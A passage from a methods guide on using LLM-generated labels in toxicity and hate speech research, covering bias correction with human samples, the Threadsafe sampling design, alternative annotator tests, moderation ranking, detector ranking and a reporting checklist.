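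Keeping the model's probabilities helped in every comparison, because keeping only the most likely label discards the difference between a probability of 0.55 and one of 0.98 when both become "hate speech". Across this corpus and two others, probabilities reduced the error by 3% to 21% with PPI and by 1% to 4% with DSL. The gain is smaller with DSL because DSL already captures part of the information that the probabilities would add. Researchers should usually keep the probabilities, since they take little effort to collect.

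Uncorrected labels sometimes did better than any of these methods. Qwen's uncorrected single labels had an error of only 3.26 on the hate speech comments. But on a corpus of news sentences, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities had an error of 16.8, compared with 12.35 for human labels alone. A researcher can't tell which case applies without human labels, and collecting more of them reduces the error only if the researcher uses them to correct the result.

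### Threadsafe: choosing which comments people label

A uniform random sample can waste human labels. To find out whether toxicity rises with reply depth, a researcher learns most from comments that are unusually deep or shallow, but a uniform sample consists mostly of comments at ordinary depths. Yue and Vance designed Threadsafe to direct human labels to the comments that matter most for a particular result. It has five steps:

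1. The LLM and some cheap classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small pilot sample, which uses 10% of the budget.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the conversation.
4. People label the rest of the budget in four waves. Before each wave, the researcher refits the model and uses it to set every remaining comment's chance of selection.
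5. The researcher adds up the model's predictions and corrects them with the human labels, dividing each correction by the comment's chance of selection, as in PPI and DSL.

For a single result, the chance of selection is roughly proportional to

weight in the result × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the predicted probability that people will call the comment toxic. A comment with p = 0.5 is about 3.6 times as likely to be selected as one with p = 0.02 and the same weight. Because the model could be confidently wrong, at least a tenth of each wave is a uniform random draw.

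Yue and Vance prove that estimates of results such as the depth slope are right on average, however bad the LLM is. A bad LLM only makes them less precise. The proof holds only if each comment's chance of selection is known, so a researcher can't drop a comment from the sample because it is unpleasant to label.

They tested the method on corpora in which every comment already has a gold label, hiding the labels and revealing only those each method selected. A 95% interval should contain the result from the full set of gold labels in 95% of these simulated audits. The table shows how often the intervals contained it, with the worst combination of labeller, corpus and result in brackets. These figures also cover estimates of how false positives change with depth and thread size. The last column compares interval widths for the main results at 1,000 to 8,000 labels.

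| Method | Success with 250 labels | Success with 1,000–8,000 labels | Threadsafe's width ÷ this method's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threadsafe | 95% (92%) | 95% (92%) | – |
| DSL | 93% (79%) | 94% (87%) | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89% (55%) | 94% (68%) | 0.63 |
| Stratified sample | 93% (69%) | 95% (89%) | 0.76 |
| Human labels alone | 90% (59%) | 94% (80%) | 0.51 |

DSL would need about 1.8 times as many human labels to match Threadsafe's precision. A stratified sample, which spreads the human labels over groups such as flagged and unflagged comments at different depths, did about as well as DSL and may be easier to organise.

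Yue and Vance also tested a shortcut that estimates how often each LLM answer is right and applies those rates to the whole corpus without the final correction. Its intervals contained the right result in 21% of audits with 250 labels and only 5% with 8,000. If 23% of flagged comments are toxic overall but the share is lower deep in threads, the shortcut still applies 23% everywhere. More labels narrow the intervals without correcting this error.

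On the news comments, Threadsafe's typical margin of error for the depth slope was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are enough to reject Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 can't distinguish the crowd's slight fall of 0.12 from no trend. Measuring whether toxicity spreads from comment to reply takes more labels, because people have to label both the comment and the reply. Detecting a labeller's distortion of that result generally took 8,000 to 16,000 labels on the news comments, and in some cases 16,000 weren't enough.

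A "label" here is a gold label based on all of a comment's raters. Most of these comments have four raters, so 1,000 labels would take at least about 4,000 individual judgements. Using one rater per comment requires fewer judgements, but it makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. It also changes what the study measures when the result depends on pairs of comments, as the reply risk ratio does. Threadsafe sends annotators more of the comments likely to be toxic, which increases their exposure to abuse.

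### The alternative annotator test

Some researchers want to know whether an LLM can take the place of a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each comment, calculate what share of the remaining annotators agree with the LLM, and what share agree with the person set aside.
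2. Count the comments on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and those on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the LLM's share of comments is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
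4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the LLM and one crowd worker label 100 comments and differ on 20. The other annotators side with the worker on six of these and with the LLM on five, and split evenly on the other nine. Counting the 80 agreements and nine ties for both, the LLM does at least as well on 94 comments and the worker on 95. The LLM's 0.94 is well above 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so it wins against this worker.

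The test can give badly wrong results when toxic comments are rare. On Civil Comments, a single rater flags 10% of comments, and most of the other raters disagree with about six in ten of those flags. A program that never flags anything would therefore be closer to the other raters than that rater is on about 6% of comments and further from them on about 4%, so it would pass without finding a single toxic comment. Calderon and colleagues saw something similar when summaries were scored for consistency. A small Mistral model passed because it mostly gave the top score, as people did 89% of the time. They propose giving rare labels more weight.

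Passing the test also doesn't rule out systematic errors. Yue and Vance's imaginary labeller, with a kappa of 0.58, creates a false rise in toxicity with depth. It misses toxicity in 2% of all comments and wrongly flags about 7%, so it makes roughly as many errors as a single crowd rater. With enough comments, it would pass against crowd workers, because the result depends on how many errors a labeller makes, not where they fall. An LLM can also pass because the annotators are careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree. They also warn that the only annotator who recognises a comment as hateful may belong to the targeted group. A test that rewards agreement with the other annotators would treat that person's vote as an error, unless the researcher gives minority votes more weight.

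The test requires the same annotators to label many of the same comments, which is unusual in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per comment, replaces one with the LLM's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The LLM passes if the replacement reliably increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. A program that never flags a comment as toxic would fail when toxic comments are rare, because it would cut alpha roughly in half.

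On 300 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, the alpha among human raters was 0.53, so an LLM could lower it to about 0.48 and still pass. None of the eleven LLMs, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed when prompted to reason step by step. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs, each using its best prompt, passed with all the raters pooled. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx raters. A pass for the whole pool can therefore hide a poor match with one group. The new test also can't detect errors that the LLM and the raters share.

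### Sorting comments for human review

A labeller that can't reliably identify hateful comments may still rank most of them near the top of a list. In Tonneau and colleagues' representative Twitter samples, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of classifier scores. About 290 in every 100,000 tweets are hateful, so moderators who read the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets out of 100,000 would find about 145 hateful ones, or one in every 22, compared with one in every 345 if they read at random.

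These scores came from Perspective, which is not an LLM. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no labels in this study, and those can't be used to rank tweets. Researchers who want to rank tweets with an LLM should ask it for a score or a probability and test the ranking on a representative sample.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who review tweets in order of predicted hatefulness and early engagement, such as likes and replies. With the numbers of moderators Twitter reported, this would prevent about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English tweets and $21 million a year for German ones. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction, partly because the classifiers are worse at ranking Arabic tweets.

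When moderators review only the comments an LLM scores highest, they can correct wrong flags but can't catch the hateful comments it missed. They should therefore also check a random sample of low-scoring comments. Researchers also need such a sample to estimate how much hate a platform contains, because hate is much more common among high-scoring comments than on the platform as a whole.

### Ranking detection systems

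LLM labels might also help to decide which of several hate speech detectors is best, even if many of the labels are wrong. Piot and colleagues tested this with simulated detectors, made by randomly flipping a certain percentage of the human majority labels. They scored each detector against the human labels and against an LLM's labels, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

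Mistral Nemo's labels had a tau of about 0.95 on all three corpora, although their kappa with the human majority was only about 0.3. On Measuring Hate Speech, Llama 3.1's labels had a kappa of 0.02 but a tau of 0.79. DeepSeek's labels had a kappa slightly below zero and a tau of −0.75, meaning they ranked the detectors in nearly the reverse order.

The test is easy because the imaginary detectors differ only in how many random errors they make. An LLM that agrees with people even slightly more often than chance will tend to give lower scores to detectors with more flipped labels. Real detectors also make systematic errors. If a detector flags too many comments containing "you" and the LLM does the same, the LLM's labels will make that detector look better than it is. Before relying on a ranking, researchers should check it against human labels for a few real detectors. They shouldn't report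 the scores from LLM labels, since F1 scores based on Llama's and DeepSeek's labels were typically about 0.35 lower than those based on human labels.

### Using disagreement between models to find hard cases

Two LLMs are more likely to disagree on texts that also divide people, so their disagreements can show where a codebook is unclear. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that researchers first apply the codebook by hand to a small random sample and revise the codebook. In their procedure, researchers then check that several LLMs can follow it, have people review texts on which those LLMs disagree, and revise the codebook again before labelling the whole corpus. For the ambiguity that remains, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of results instead of a single one.

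By their figures, two LLMs disagree on about 25% of the texts that split human coders and 8% of those that don't. If 30% of the texts in a corpus would split human coders, these hard cases would make up about 57% of the texts the two LLMs disagree on. Reviewers who read only the texts the LLMs disagree on would find hard cases nearly twice as fast as by reading at random, but they would miss three quarters of them, so it helps to use more than two models.

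Reviewers who read only the comments on which the models disagree will miss those that every model mislabels in the same way, as can happen with harmless comments that use "you" many times. They should therefore also read a random sample of the comments on which the models agree. If the models are all wrong on 5% of these, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors.

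### A reporting checklist

A study that uses LLM labels should report:

- the full prompt, the definition of toxicity, the model version, the dates of labelling and the cut
- how many people labelled each comment, what instructions and context they had, and how well they agreed
- how the researchers chose the comments for human labelling, and each comment's chance of selection
- the LLM's flag rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate, both overall and for each group, platform or reply depth that the study compares
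- how many labels are missing, and the lowest and highest results they allow
- the main result from the LLM's labels alone, from the human sample alone and after correction, with an interval for the last two
- every model and prompt the researchers tried, including those they rejected
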